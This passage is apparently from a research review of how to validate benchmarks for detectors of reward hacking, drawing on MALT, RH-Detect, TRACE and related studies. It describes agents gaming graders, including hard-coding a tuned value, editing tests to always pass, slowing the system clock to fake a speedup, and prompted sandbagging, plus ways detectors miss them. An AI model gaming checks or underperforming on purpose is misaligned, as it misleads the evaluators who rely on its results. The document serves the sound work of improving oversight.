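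A benchmark needs a definition of reward hacking before anyone can make these inferences. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate why with two people who use the word "aggressiveness" differently. One means open assault on others, and the other also includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it doesn't. Such disagreements are common in machine learning. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.

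Of the definitions of reward hacking described so far, NIST's depends on the evaluator's intent, Li and colleagues' on subverting the measurement, and ImpossibleBench's on breaking explicit instructions. NIST's definition applies whether or not the model understood, or should have understood, that its solution went against the evaluator's intent.

An imaginary agent has to speed up a slow forecasting program. A grader runs the program on one dataset, checks that the forecasts are accurate, and rewards speed. The program spends most of its running time searching for the best smoothing value, which controls how strongly the forecast follows recent data. The agent runs the search once, gets 0.37, writes that number into the program and deletes the search. The program is now ten times faster and its forecasts for the grader's dataset are as good as before, but they would be poor for data that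 needs a different value. The task neither allowed nor forbade fixed values.

| Definition of a hack | What settles the label | Label for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | The wording of the task | Clean |
| Subverting the measurement, read narrowly | Whether the agent interfered with the grader or its data | Clean |
| Subverting the measurement, read broadly | Whether the score still reflects how good the program is | Hack |
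| Going against the evaluator's intent | Whether the evaluator wanted a program that works on other data | Hack if so, otherwise clean |

Real cases are just as hard to classify. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, found agents searching a project's version history for information about its future state. Programmers routinely consult version histories, so an agent that does this breaks no rule unless the task forbids it. But an evaluator testing whether the agent could work out the repair would call it cheating.

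Changing the definition of a hack can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a benchmark has 80 undisputed hacks, 80 undisputed clean runs and 40 borderline runs like the forecasting example. A strict detector flags only the undisputed hacks, and a broad detector also flags the borderline runs. If a hack requires breaking an instruction, the borderline runs are clean, so the strict detector makes no errors and the broad one has a false positive rate of 33% (40 of 120 clean runs). If a hack is instead a violation of the evaluator's intent, and the evaluator wanted general solutions, the borderline runs are hacks. The broad detector then makes no errors, and the strict one catches only 67% of hacks (80 of 120).

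The right definition of reward hacking depends on its use. NIST is concerned with evaluations, where an unintended solution can make a model look more capable than it is and can disadvantage models that follow the intent, so intent is the natural standard. A developer who wants to know whether a model disobeys its users needs a definition based on instructions. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of those instructions as a separate issue.

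A definition based on intent can be hard to apply when the transcript doesn't reveal what the evaluator wanted. For example, the forecasting agent's commands don't show whether the program will ever run on other data. If a benchmark labels this run a hack without telling the detector what the evaluator wanted, the detector's score depends partly on guessing. The benchmark should give the detector the same statement of intent that it would have in deployment.

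### From the labels to the score

Scoring is the inference from a detector's answers to its score on one set of transcripts. It holds if the labels are correct under the stated definition and the metric reflects the errors that matter to the user. Benchmark makers can support it by asking reviewers who did not help build the dataset to relabel a random sample using only the written definition.

The relabelled sample should include transcripts labelled clean, because unnoticed hacks in them can reverse the ranking of detectors. If 5% of these transcripts contain a hack, a perfect detector will appear to have a 5% false positive rate and will look worse than a detector that misses only those hacks. If relabelling changed which detector ranked first, or moved the rates by more than the user could tolerate, the argument for construct validity would fail.

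### From these transcripts to others like them

A benchmark is a sample, and generalisation is the inference that other transcripts from the same source would give about the same score. If a detector catches 85 of 100 hacked transcripts, its true positive rate in the sample is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 91%. The interval should be wider if many of the transcripts share a scenario or a prompt, because a detector that catches one of them is likely to catch the others.

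Messick describes a conflict between examining a few tasks in depth and covering enough tasks to generalise. Long tasks make this conflict worse. HackBench's trajectories are long and realistic, but they come from only 13 research tasks. A detector could score well because it is especially suited to tasks about training small language models, and that advantage might not carry over to other tasks.

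The most direct check is to rebuild the benchmark with the same definition and list of hack types, but with new scenarios, new prompts and a different model writing the transcripts. If each detector scored about the same on both versions, that would support the inference. If the scores changed sharply with the model that wrote the transcripts, the original results would only show how well the detectors work on one model's writing.

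### From planted hacks to natural ones

Extrapolation extends the result to hacks that nobody planted. A benchmark can pass every earlier check and still fail this one, because the earlier checks use only transcripts made the same way as the benchmark's. Direct evidence would come from running the same detector, with the same threshold, on natural hacks and on ordinary honest runs.

Such evidence is often unavailable. Messick accepts that testers must sometimes do without a comparison against a criterion, for instance because samples are small or the criterion is contaminated. They must then rely more on evidence that the test measures its construct and that the construct matters for the outcome. For a detection benchmark, this would include evidence that detectors respond to the hack rather than its surroundings, and that the planted hacks resemble natural ones in type, concealment and position.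 This evidence makes extrapolation to natural hacks more plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate the true positive rate on them.

Benchmark scores would be a poor guide to real detection if the detector had a much lower true positive rate on natural hacks than on the benchmark, or a much higher false positive rate on ordinary honest work. The false positive rate is easier to check because honest runs are plentiful. If the true positive rate falls, the kinds of hack the detector misses indicate why. If it misses only kinds that the benchmark lacks, the benchmark is too narrow, and its makers can add those kinds. If it also misses natural hacks of kinds it caught when they were planted, it probably relied on some trace of how the makers planted them, and more examples made the same way wouldn't help.

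### From the rates to a decision

Even if the benchmark rates hold for real reward hacking, they aren't enough to decide whether to rely on the detector. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that supporting what a score means is a different concern from supporting how people use it, and that calling both "validity" has held the field back. Messick treats both as part of one judgement, but he too wants testers to weigh a proposed use against its alternatives.

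The detector from the earlier example, which catches 85% of hacks and flags 5% of clean runs, shows how the two differ. In 10,000 transcripts of which 2% contain a hack, it flags 660, and 170 of those are real hacks. A team with time to read 200 transcripts can expect to find about 52 hacks if it picks them at random from the flagged ones, compared with four if it picks at random from all 10,000. This justifies using the detector to choose which transcripts people read.

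Using it to disqualify runs automatically is much harder to defend, because the team would throw out 490 honest runs along with the 170 hacked ones. The evidence for the two rates is the same for both uses, and only the decision differs. A finding about the consequences of that decision could therefore defeat the argument even if every measurement in it were correct.

### Why a successful prediction isn't enough

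We can measure predictive validity directly, without the chain, by checking whether detectors with higher benchmark scores also catch more natural hacks. Cronbach and Meehl accept this for narrow purposes. For example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks if the block test predicts something the employer does care about. But Cronbach and Meehl add that people who use tests usually have to make predictions about new situations, where nobody has measured a correlation yet, and that those predictions depend on knowing what the test measures.

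A benchmark score could predict real detection by accident. For example, a company's agents might hack mostly after many failed attempts, making hacked runs longer than honest ones. A benchmark's makers might insert extra commands to create hacks, which would also make the hacked transcripts longer. A detector that responds mainly to length would then do well on both, and across a dozen detectors, the benchmark score could correlate strongly with success on the company's data.

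Then the company limits every run to 100 commands, and hacked and honest runs become equally long. The detector's performance on real runs falls towards chance, while its benchmark score stays the same. The original correlation did not show that the detector relied on length. A simple experiment would have revealed this by shortening the hacked transcripts without removing the hacks and checking whether the detector still flagged them.

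A poor correlation can also mislead. Messick notes that a correlation between test scores and a criterion is evidence about the validity of both. If a company counts as natural hacks only the cases its existing detector has flagged, a new detector that finds other kinds of hacks will seem to raise false alarms. Its high benchmark score will then look like a failed prediction, even though the error is in the company's labels.

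## How do machine-learning researchers test the construct validity of a benchmark?

Machine-learning researchers have traditionally judged a system by how well it predicts data held back from training. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argued that this isn't enough when nobody can observe the quantity of interest directly. One of their examples is software used in the US health system to pick patients for programmes of extra care. Many of these models predict a patient's future costs as a proxy for need. But Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs, partly because their access to care differed, and only 18% of the patients one model picked were Black. Such a model can predict costs accurately for new patients and still pick the wrong people. Similarly, a reward-hack detector can do well on held-out benchmark transcripts and still fail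 to detect real reward hacking.

*Measurement and Fairness* appeared at a conference in 2021, the same year Raji and colleagues published *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a critique of general-purpose benchmarks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites that critique for its warning that overgeneralised results erode the credibility of evaluation.

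Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) divide measurement into four levels in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. For a detection benchmark, the background concept is a loose idea of recognising reward hacking, and the systematised concept is a written definition with a list of types. The instrument is the set of transcripts and the scoring rule, and the measurements are the detectors' results. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers seem to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument.

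Recent papers suggest that practice has changed slowly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes construct validity as central to measurement but still a minor concern in AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws 730 items from 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices, and identifies construct validity as a key challenge. It excludes AI agent testing because best practices for it have only begun to develop.

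### What 445 benchmark papers did

Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those for relevance, leaving 522. On a test sample of 50 papers, the model's decisions had an F1 of 84% against human labels. Twenty-nine experts then checked the 522 by hand and kept 445.

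One expert answered the same questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on it. A second expert sorted the answers into standard categories. Two experts separately reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing on about 76% of papers, so the shares in the table are approximate.

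| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |

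The 53.4% is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Bean and colleagues recorded how benchmark makers chose their items, but not whether the makers justified their choices. They report that the makers used only easily obtained data in 12.3% of papers and combined it with other sources in 27.0%, though elsewhere they seem to use 27.0% as the total for both groups. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% contained items generated by a language model, as TRACE does.

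From these findings Bean and colleagues drew up a checklist with eight parts:

- define the phenomenon, and measure its components separately;
- measure only that phenomenon, and control for other skills the task requires;
- choose items that represent the whole range of tasks;
- report the limits of any reused dataset;
- check whether models have already seen the items in training;
- report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models;
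- analyse the errors that models make;
- justify the benchmark's validity, including its relevance to real applications.

They try the checklist on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K does well on several points, including its definition and its newly written questions. But models scored much lower on a fresh set of similar questions, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data. A detector trained on published hack transcripts could likewise score lower on new ones.

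The review only covers papers up to 2024, so it doesn't include TRACE, RH-Detect or HackBench. The checklist also depends on its users' judgement. A benchmark's maker can complete every item and still have no evidence about hacks that nobody planted, because comparing the benchmark with a realistic setting is only one way to justify validity.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim someone wants to make from a score. They distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which can't. Their framework uses five forms of validity: content (coverage of the subject), criterion (prediction of a known standard), construct (measurement of the intended ability), external (performance in other settings) and consequential (the effects of using the score). The evidence needed depends on how far the claim is from what was measured.

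Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a developer claims only that a model can answer such questions, the score measures that ability directly, and the developer mainly has to show that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. A claim about scientific question-answering in general also needs criterion validity. Salaudeen and colleagues find some support for this in the gap between human experts and models, but no evidence that GPQA scores predict later performance. For a claim about general reasoning, the developer would also have to show that GPQA measures reasoning rather than memorised knowledge, and Salaudeen and colleagues consider it uncertain whether it does.

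A detector's developer could make similar claims:

| Claim | What the developer must add to the benchmark score |
|---|---|
| It catches 85% of hacks in transcripts made like these | Evidence that the sample covers the intended types and that results hold on new transcripts |
| It will catch most hacks in a company's own runs | Evidence that benchmark scores predict detection in those runs |
| It can recognise reward hacking | Evidence that scores reflect this ability and not another one |

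Salaudeen and colleagues would let the developer support the claim about a company's runs by showing that benchmark scores predict detection there, without settling what the benchmark measures. They disagree with Messick's view that all validity comes under construct validity, and worry that it undervalues tests that are useful for practical decisions. Their position suits a company whose agents and tasks stay much the same, but it is riskier when conditions change, as in the earlier example of the detector that relied on transcript length.

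When no one can measure the criterion, Salaudeen and colleagues rely on an argument through the construct, and that argument requires a nomological network. They say that no such explicit network exists for AI abilities. Researchers therefore have to assemble the evidence in parts, and four methods can provide some of it.

### Checking the contents

A content check compares a benchmark's items with a written description of what they should cover. The makers can draw up a grid with types of hack in the rows and features such as position or concealment in the columns. Reviewers who didn't build the benchmark then read the transcripts with the labels hidden and put each one in a cell. An empty cell is a gap in coverage. If reviewers often put a transcript in a different cell from the one its makers intended, either the transcript or the description is unclear.

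A benchmark also needs enough transcripts of each type of hack to measure how well a detector catches that type. TRACE has 268 hacked transcripts and 54 types of hack, or about five per type if each transcript counts once. If a detector catches four of five, its true positive rate for that type is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%, so TRACE can't reliably show which types a detector handles well.

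Sensible proportions depend on the use. Equal numbers of each type make it easier to compare results across types, while realistic numbers give a more useful average. If w is a type's share of all hacks, the overall rate is

true positive rate = w₁ × TPR₁ + w₂ × TPR₂ + …

Suppose a detector catches 95% of edited tests and 40% of fabricated results. On a benchmark where 80% of hacks are edited tests and the rest are fabricated results, it catches 84% of all hacks. At a company with the opposite mix, it would catch 51%, even if it did equally well on planted and natural hacks of each type. A company that knew its own mix could correct for this by reweighting the benchmark's results for each type.

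A benchmark that covers every listed type can also miss a feature nobody thought to list. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so an AI benchmark built from them could cover every topic and still fail to predict how models do with larger numbers. Similarly, a set of planted hacks might include every listed type but confine each hack to a single command, while some natural hacks span several.

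Experts can find gaps in a benchmark before anyone has labelled a natural transcript. But they can only compare it with their existing list of hacks, and they can't learn from the benchmark which hacks the list omits or how common each type is in practice.

### Shortcut baselines

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label without being part of the hack. Researchers look for shortcuts by giving a simple classifier only superficial information, such as a transcript's length, number of commands, formatting or word frequencies. If the classifier beats chance, a detector could also score above chance without understanding what the agent did.

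The test for length needs no training. A researcher ranks all the transcripts from longest to shortest and calculates the AUROC as if length were a suspicion score. In a dataset of TRACE's size, a feature unrelated to the labels would give an AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of cases. A result of 0.70 would mean that length helps predict the label, and so would 0.30, since a detector could give shorter transcripts higher suspicion scores.

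Wording has too many features for a simple ranking, so the researcher trains a classifier on one set of transcripts and tests it on another. Transcripts that share a scenario must all go in the same set. Otherwise the classifier can recognise the scenario, and its score will be too high.

A classifier that uses only wording can score well even on a sound benchmark, because the command that replaces a test with one that always passes has characteristic words that a detector should notice. A fairer test first removes the hacked commands, along with the same number of commands from the clean transcripts. If the classifier still beats chance, the surrounding text reveals the label. HackBench's synthetic cases would suit this test if researchers paired them with their unedited originals, because only the repaired outputs would still differ.

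Even then, the surroundings can contain legitimate evidence. An agent that fails repeatedly may be more likely to cheat, so a detector that is more likely to flag a hack after many failures could be right to do so. This helps in practice only if natural hacks follow the same pattern, and researchers would need natural transcripts to check that.

Even if the data contains a shortcut, a particular detector may not use it. If the shortcut is transcript length, researchers can check whether the detector flags long clean transcripts more often than short clean ones. They can also score the detector on pairs of hacked and clean transcripts of equal length. If its AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.65 on these pairs, much of its original score probably came from length or something related to it.

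Bean and colleagues recommend similar baselines for skills that make a test harder than it should be. They found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured answers in formats such as JSON, which can be difficult for models whatever the question. They advise testing such skills separately and allowing retries. For HackBench, a researcher could test one such skill by quoting a command to the detector and asking for the command's number in the transcript.

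Shortcut tests use the benchmark's own labels and can reveal a serious flaw. They are less useful for showing that a benchmark is sound, because a large language model may pick up a pattern that the simple classifiers lacked the features to detect.

### Convergent and discriminant correlations

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix. Convergent validity requires that two measures of the same trait correlate even when the methods differ. Discriminant validity requires, in part, that measures of different traits correlate less, even when they share a method.

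For reward hacking, the traits could be detecting hacks and finding ordinary bugs, and the methods could be synthetic and natural transcripts. The matrix below is an invented example in which researchers scored 20 detectors on all four resulting tests and correlated the scores across detectors.

| | Hacks, synthetic | Bugs, synthetic | Hacks, natural | Bugs, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hacks, synthetic** | 1 | | | |
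| **Bugs, synthetic** | 0.80 | 1 | | |
| **Hacks, natural** | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1 | |
| **Bugs, natural** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

Detectors' scores for finding hacks in synthetic transcripts correlate 0.45 with their scores for finding hacks in natural ones, but 0.80 with their scores for finding bugs in the same synthetic transcripts. Squaring these correlations shows that the two sets of hack-detection scores share 20% of their variance, while the two sets of scores on synthetic transcripts share 64%. The type of transcript therefore explains more of the differences between detectors than the skill being tested does. A laboratory that chose a detector by its synthetic hack-detection score would mostly be selecting for the ability to read synthetic transcripts.

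Much of the 0.80 correlation between finding hacks and finding bugs seems to come from the shared format. If it came from the two skills being closely related, synthetic hack detection should also correlate strongly with bug finding on natural transcripts, but that correlation is only 0.35.

Unreliable scores could also explain part of the pattern. A score is unreliable if it changes when someone repeats the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Researchers have few natural hacks, so scores on them may be unreliable. If the synthetic hack score has a reliability of 0.9 and the natural one has a reliability of 0.5, the estimated correlation without measurement error is 0.45 / √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67. If both synthetic tests have a reliability of 0.9, the same correction raises their correlation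 from 0.80 to 0.89, so the format would still matter more.

The number of detectors also limits how precisely researchers can estimate the correlation. With 20 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0.01 to 0.74, and for 0.80 from 0.55 to 0.92. With the six detectors that Quan and colleagues tested in RH-Detect, the interval for 0.45 would run from −0.57 to 0.92. Researchers can get more detectors by varying the prompts of a few models, but detectors built on the same model aren't independent.

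Researchers can calculate the 0.80 from synthetic labels alone. A value that high gives them reason to doubt that the benchmark isolates hack detection, even before they see a natural hack. The 0.45 requires labels for natural transcripts. Without those labels, researchers can instead compare planted hacks from different sources, such as transcripts that a model wrote and transcripts where an agent chose to cheat. Low agreement between them would count against any claim that covers both, though high agreement would be harder to interpret.

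Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated can be falsely reassuring. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, uses arrests as a measure of crime. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also use arrests, and this agreement would hide that arrests omit many crimes and include false accusations. Two hack benchmarks could agree for a similar reason if language models wrote both and left the same traces in them.

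### Latent-variable models

Correlations between benchmarks are hard to interpret because strong models tend to do well on almost everything. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), found an average correlation of 0.64 between pairs of tasks in a set of 19 reasoning tasks. These included tracking shuffled objects, recognising sarcasm and recommending films. A correlation of 0.64 between synthetic and natural hack detection would be weak evidence of a specific skill, since unrelated tests often correlate as strongly.

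Latent-variable models try to separate specific abilities from such general effects. The simplest version is

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a model's scores on the tests, f is its levels of a smaller number of unobserved abilities, and e is error specific to each test. The matrix L contains the loadings, which give the strength of the link between each ability and each test. With standardised scores, two tests that load 0.8 and 0.7 on one shared ability, and have nothing else in common, should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The software looks for loadings that reproduce all the observed correlations as closely as possible.

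Kearns argues that this approach often measures a language model's size rather than an ability. Bigger models usually score higher on every test, so the calculation finds one dominant factor that mostly reflects the number of parameters. Observational scaling laws, a rival method from computer science, have the same problem. They summarise the scores by principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of tests that account for the most variation and includes no separate error term for each test.

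The alternative that Kearns proposes, the structured capabilities model, makes ability depend partly on size and the scores depend on ability. In simplified form,

x′ = L(w log n + ε) + e,

where n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size on each ability, and ε is the part of ability that size doesn't explain. The transformed score x′ allows for guessing. If a model gets a share b of the answers right and guessing would give c, the main part of the transformation is log((b − c) / (1 − b)). On a task with two options, where c is 0.5, a score of 75% becomes 0, a score near 50% becomes a large negative number and a score near 100% a large positive one.

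Kearns took 4,395 models' scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of open models' results, and chose to model five abilities after comparing the data with random data. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

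Kearns attributes this improvement to including size, but another result in the thesis suggests it came from transforming the scores. A model with transformed scores and no size variable divided the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit.

Kearns tested prediction by holding out one task at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task to fit the relationship between abilities and scores, then predicted the top 20%. This is harder than predicting a random 20%, because every score to be predicted is higher than those used for fitting.

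| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured capabilities model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). A single task, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of that difference. The abstract's claim that the new model predicts more accurately is true of the averages in this sample but may not hold for other tasks. Both methods predicted much better than model size alone, so scores on other tasks do help predict scores on a new one.

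The held-out tasks also came from the same benchmark as the rest and had the same multiple-choice format, so the experiment doesn't show that the estimated abilities would predict performance in a different format. Many models on the leaderboard are probably closely related. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns describes, reduced 3,862 leaderboard models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns removed only models with incomplete results, so the effective sample may be much smaller than 4,395.

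A researcher could fit a similar model to detectors' scores on several hack benchmarks, some bug-finding tests and a measure of general capability. If scores on the hack benchmarks still correlated with each other after accounting for general capability and bug finding, that would be evidence of a separate ability to detect hacks. Otherwise, a laboratory could probably do as well by choosing the most capable model it could afford.

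This analysis would require far more detectors than anyone has yet tested on the same hack benchmarks. A model with one ability and four benchmarks has eight parameters to estimate (four loadings and four error variances), but RH-Detect tested only six detectors. With enough detectors, researchers could run the analysis entirely on synthetic labels. But if every hack in the data is planted, the analysis can't distinguish an ability to recognise planted hacks from an ability to recognise reward hacking in general, because both would produce the same factor. Adding more planted hacks wouldn't solve this.

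## Do detectors score the same on synthetic and natural hacks?

The cleanest comparison of a detector's performance on planted and natural hacks would use the same threshold, hack types and reviewers for both, with transcripts of similar length. RH-Detect, HackBench and METR's MALT dataset all include natural and planted cases, but their main results don't include this comparison.

The reported results show only that detectors' scores can change a great deal from one source of transcripts to another, so a rate measured on one benchmark is a poor estimate of the rate elsewhere. They don't show that natural hacks are harder to catch than synthetic ones, and the hardest source for one detector was entirely synthetic.

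### MALT's natural hacks

METR had begun using language models to look for cheating in its evaluations, but had no labelled transcripts to test them on, so in October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). MALT has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

To find natural hacks, METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "fast path", and used some automated classification. People then reviewed every candidate. METR counts 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, in which the model either tried to bypass the task's constraints or ignored its instructions. Its summary table contains 98 separate runs, because five runs are labeled as both.

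The planted part of MALT concerns a different behaviour, sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, for example by sabotaging the task, refusing it or imitating a weaker model. This produced 1,505 transcripts. Claude often mentioned in its reasoning that it was following instructions, so METR had another model remove those mentions. A sentence beginning "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

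METR's detectors read each transcript in chunks, with the transcript's first five messages repeated in each chunk for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10. METR reports results only for transcripts that people had reviewed, which include 1,014 benign runs. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. They caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at a false positive rate of 5%, which METR estimates is about the highest rate its staff can handle when reviewing flagged transcripts during an evaluation.

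The natural behaviour therefore got the higher scores, but this is weak evidence about how detectors score on natural versus planted hacks. All the reward hacking in MALT is natural and all the prompted runs show sandbagging-like behaviour, so the two scores differ in the type of behaviour as well as in how it arose. METR tried prompting models to hack, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but found that this "did not work very well". Only one label, for reasoning about the task, appears in both groups (268 prompted runs and 15 natural ones), and METR classes it with sandbagging.

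The 87% is still one of the few published true positive rates for natural hacks. It is based on 98 hacked runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 92%. The rate may be too high for hacks in general, because METR's searches would have found conspicuous hacks more easily than subtle ones.

A detector could also score well on MALT by identifying which model produced each transcript, a shortcut that a simple baseline would reveal. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs but only 27 of the 98 hacked ones. OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the hacked runs and one of the reviewed benign runs. A rule that flagged every transcript by a model other than the two Claude models would catch 72% of the hacks, with a false positive rate of 2.6% and an AUROC of about 0.85, without using any information about what the agents did.

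METR's detectors probably gained little from this shortcut, because they worked from a prompt and had no labelled examples to show them which models hack. In METR's sandbagging test, telling detectors which model had written the transcript didn't change their performance. The risk is much greater for detectors trained on MALT.

The detectors made some basic errors. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program replaced the computer's clock with one that ran a thousand times slower, so that the program would seem fast. Its code included a comment about shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". The detector, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 on the grounds that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR also used other means to find a few obvious hacks that its detectors had missed in its evaluation of GPT-5.

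METR's test was easier than ordinary monitoring because it compared hacked runs only with entirely benign ones. It left out runs with other problems, such as giving up early, which a team monitoring its own agents can't remove in advance. When METR included those runs as negatives, false positives increased and performance fell, especially for reward hacking.

METR concludes that a detector can score well on MALT and still miss real-world risks, because the natural examples are few and similar to each other, the prompted ones are often obvious, and a model that sandbags well may leave no sign in its transcript. A detector might also be useful without scoring well, because it could ignore some of the labelled behaviours, such as reasoning about the task, which can be harmless.

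### A large drop between sources

RH-Detect allows a broader comparison because it puts transcripts from different datasets in one format and gives every detector the same prompt. Quan and colleagues compared detectors' results on MALT and TRACE with those on the other four sources they tested. Five detectors completed all six sources.

| Detector | AUROC, other four sources | AUROC, MALT and TRACE | Accuracy, other four sources | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE |
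|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.978 | 0.878 | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.978 | 0.902 | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.958 | 0.847 | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.913 | 0.791 | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.805 | 0.871 | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The four strongest detectors lost between 10.7 and 15.9 percentage points of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the share of clean transcripts a detector leaves unflagged. Most of the loss came from missed hacks, since their true positive rates fell by 25 to 28 points. The false positive rate, calculated from the published differences, rose by about 7 points for Qwen and fell slightly for the other three.

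GPT-5 Nano too missed more hacks on MALT and TRACE, where its true positive rate was about 15 points lower than on the other sources. Its accuracy still rose by 9.4 points, but only because its false positive rate was about 35 points lower. On the other sources, it flagged a large share of the clean text.

These results count against the claim that a detector's rates carry over from one source to another, and give mixed support to the weaker claim that the ranking of detectors does. Gemini had the highest AUROC on MALT and TRACE and tied for the highest on the other sources, but GPT-5 Nano moved from last to third. By accuracy, Qwen fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Nano rose from last to first. Some of this reordering is probably noise, since each accuracy on MALT and TRACE has a margin of error of about 2.5 points and the top four are within 3 points.

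### Why the drop isn't a synthetic-natural gap

Both groups in the table contain planted material, so the table isn't a clean comparison of artificial hacks with realistic ones. TRACE makes up 55% of the MALT and TRACE group, and a language model wrote all of it. The MALT portion isn't purely natural either, because Quan and colleagues count METR's prompted sabotage as reward hacking.

The two groups also differ in format, labeling and mix of hack types. MALT and TRACE contain long records of agents using tools, while most of the other material is short single responses. People reviewed the labels in MALT and TRACE, but the labels in the other sources come from a language model, a fixed rule or the way the data was made, without further checks. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that all these features vary together and describe the gap as an association between sources and scores.

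Hack type alone can cause a difference this large. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, solve programming problems in two set-ups. It could edit the tests in one, but only its solution in the other. A classifier using 15 features of the code's structure distinguished hacked from honest runs almost perfectly when the tests were editable (AUROC 0.988), but did no better than chance when they were read-only. Qwen3-8B itself, prompted as a detector, did much better with read-only tests (0.995) than with editable ones (0.672). Both set-ups used the same agent and labelling method, and the experimenters encouraged the hacks in both.

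RH-Detect's fine-tuning experiment gives separate results for each source. Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, as a detector on five sources and tested it on the sixth, holding out each source in turn. The sources include School of Reward Hacks, which consists of short tasks whose instructions state an exploitable scoring rule. Another, by a researcher who publishes as Jozdien, contains hacked answers to coding and literary questions. A third, the Matonski dataset, gives a model numerical tasks along with grader code that reads the expected answers from a file.

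| Source left out of training | How its hacks arose | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | An agent chose them in a tempting environment | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Matonski | Prompted | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| Jozdien | Prompted | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT | Partly natural, partly prompted | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | A model wrote them to order | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | Prompted | 0.869 | 0.729 |

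Training on the other sources raised detection scores in five of six cases and lowered them by 0.140 in the sixth. The sources don't rank in difficulty by whether their hacks are synthetic or natural. The wholly synthetic TRACE was the hardest source before training and was still much harder than MALT afterward. Countdown-Code, where the agent hacked without being instructed to, was among the easiest both before and after training. Its hacks all remove the same check from a test file, which probably explains why they are easy to detect better than their origin does.

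The MALT row comes closest of the six to testing whether detectors trained on planted hacks also work on natural ones. In four of the five training sources, the hacks were deliberately written or prompted, and in the fifth, Countdown-Code, an agent chose to hack in a tempting environment. Training on these sources raised the AUROC on MALT from 0.881 to 0.937, but the result had a standard deviation of 0.038 over three training runs, and some of the improvement may have come from recognising METR's prompted sabotage.

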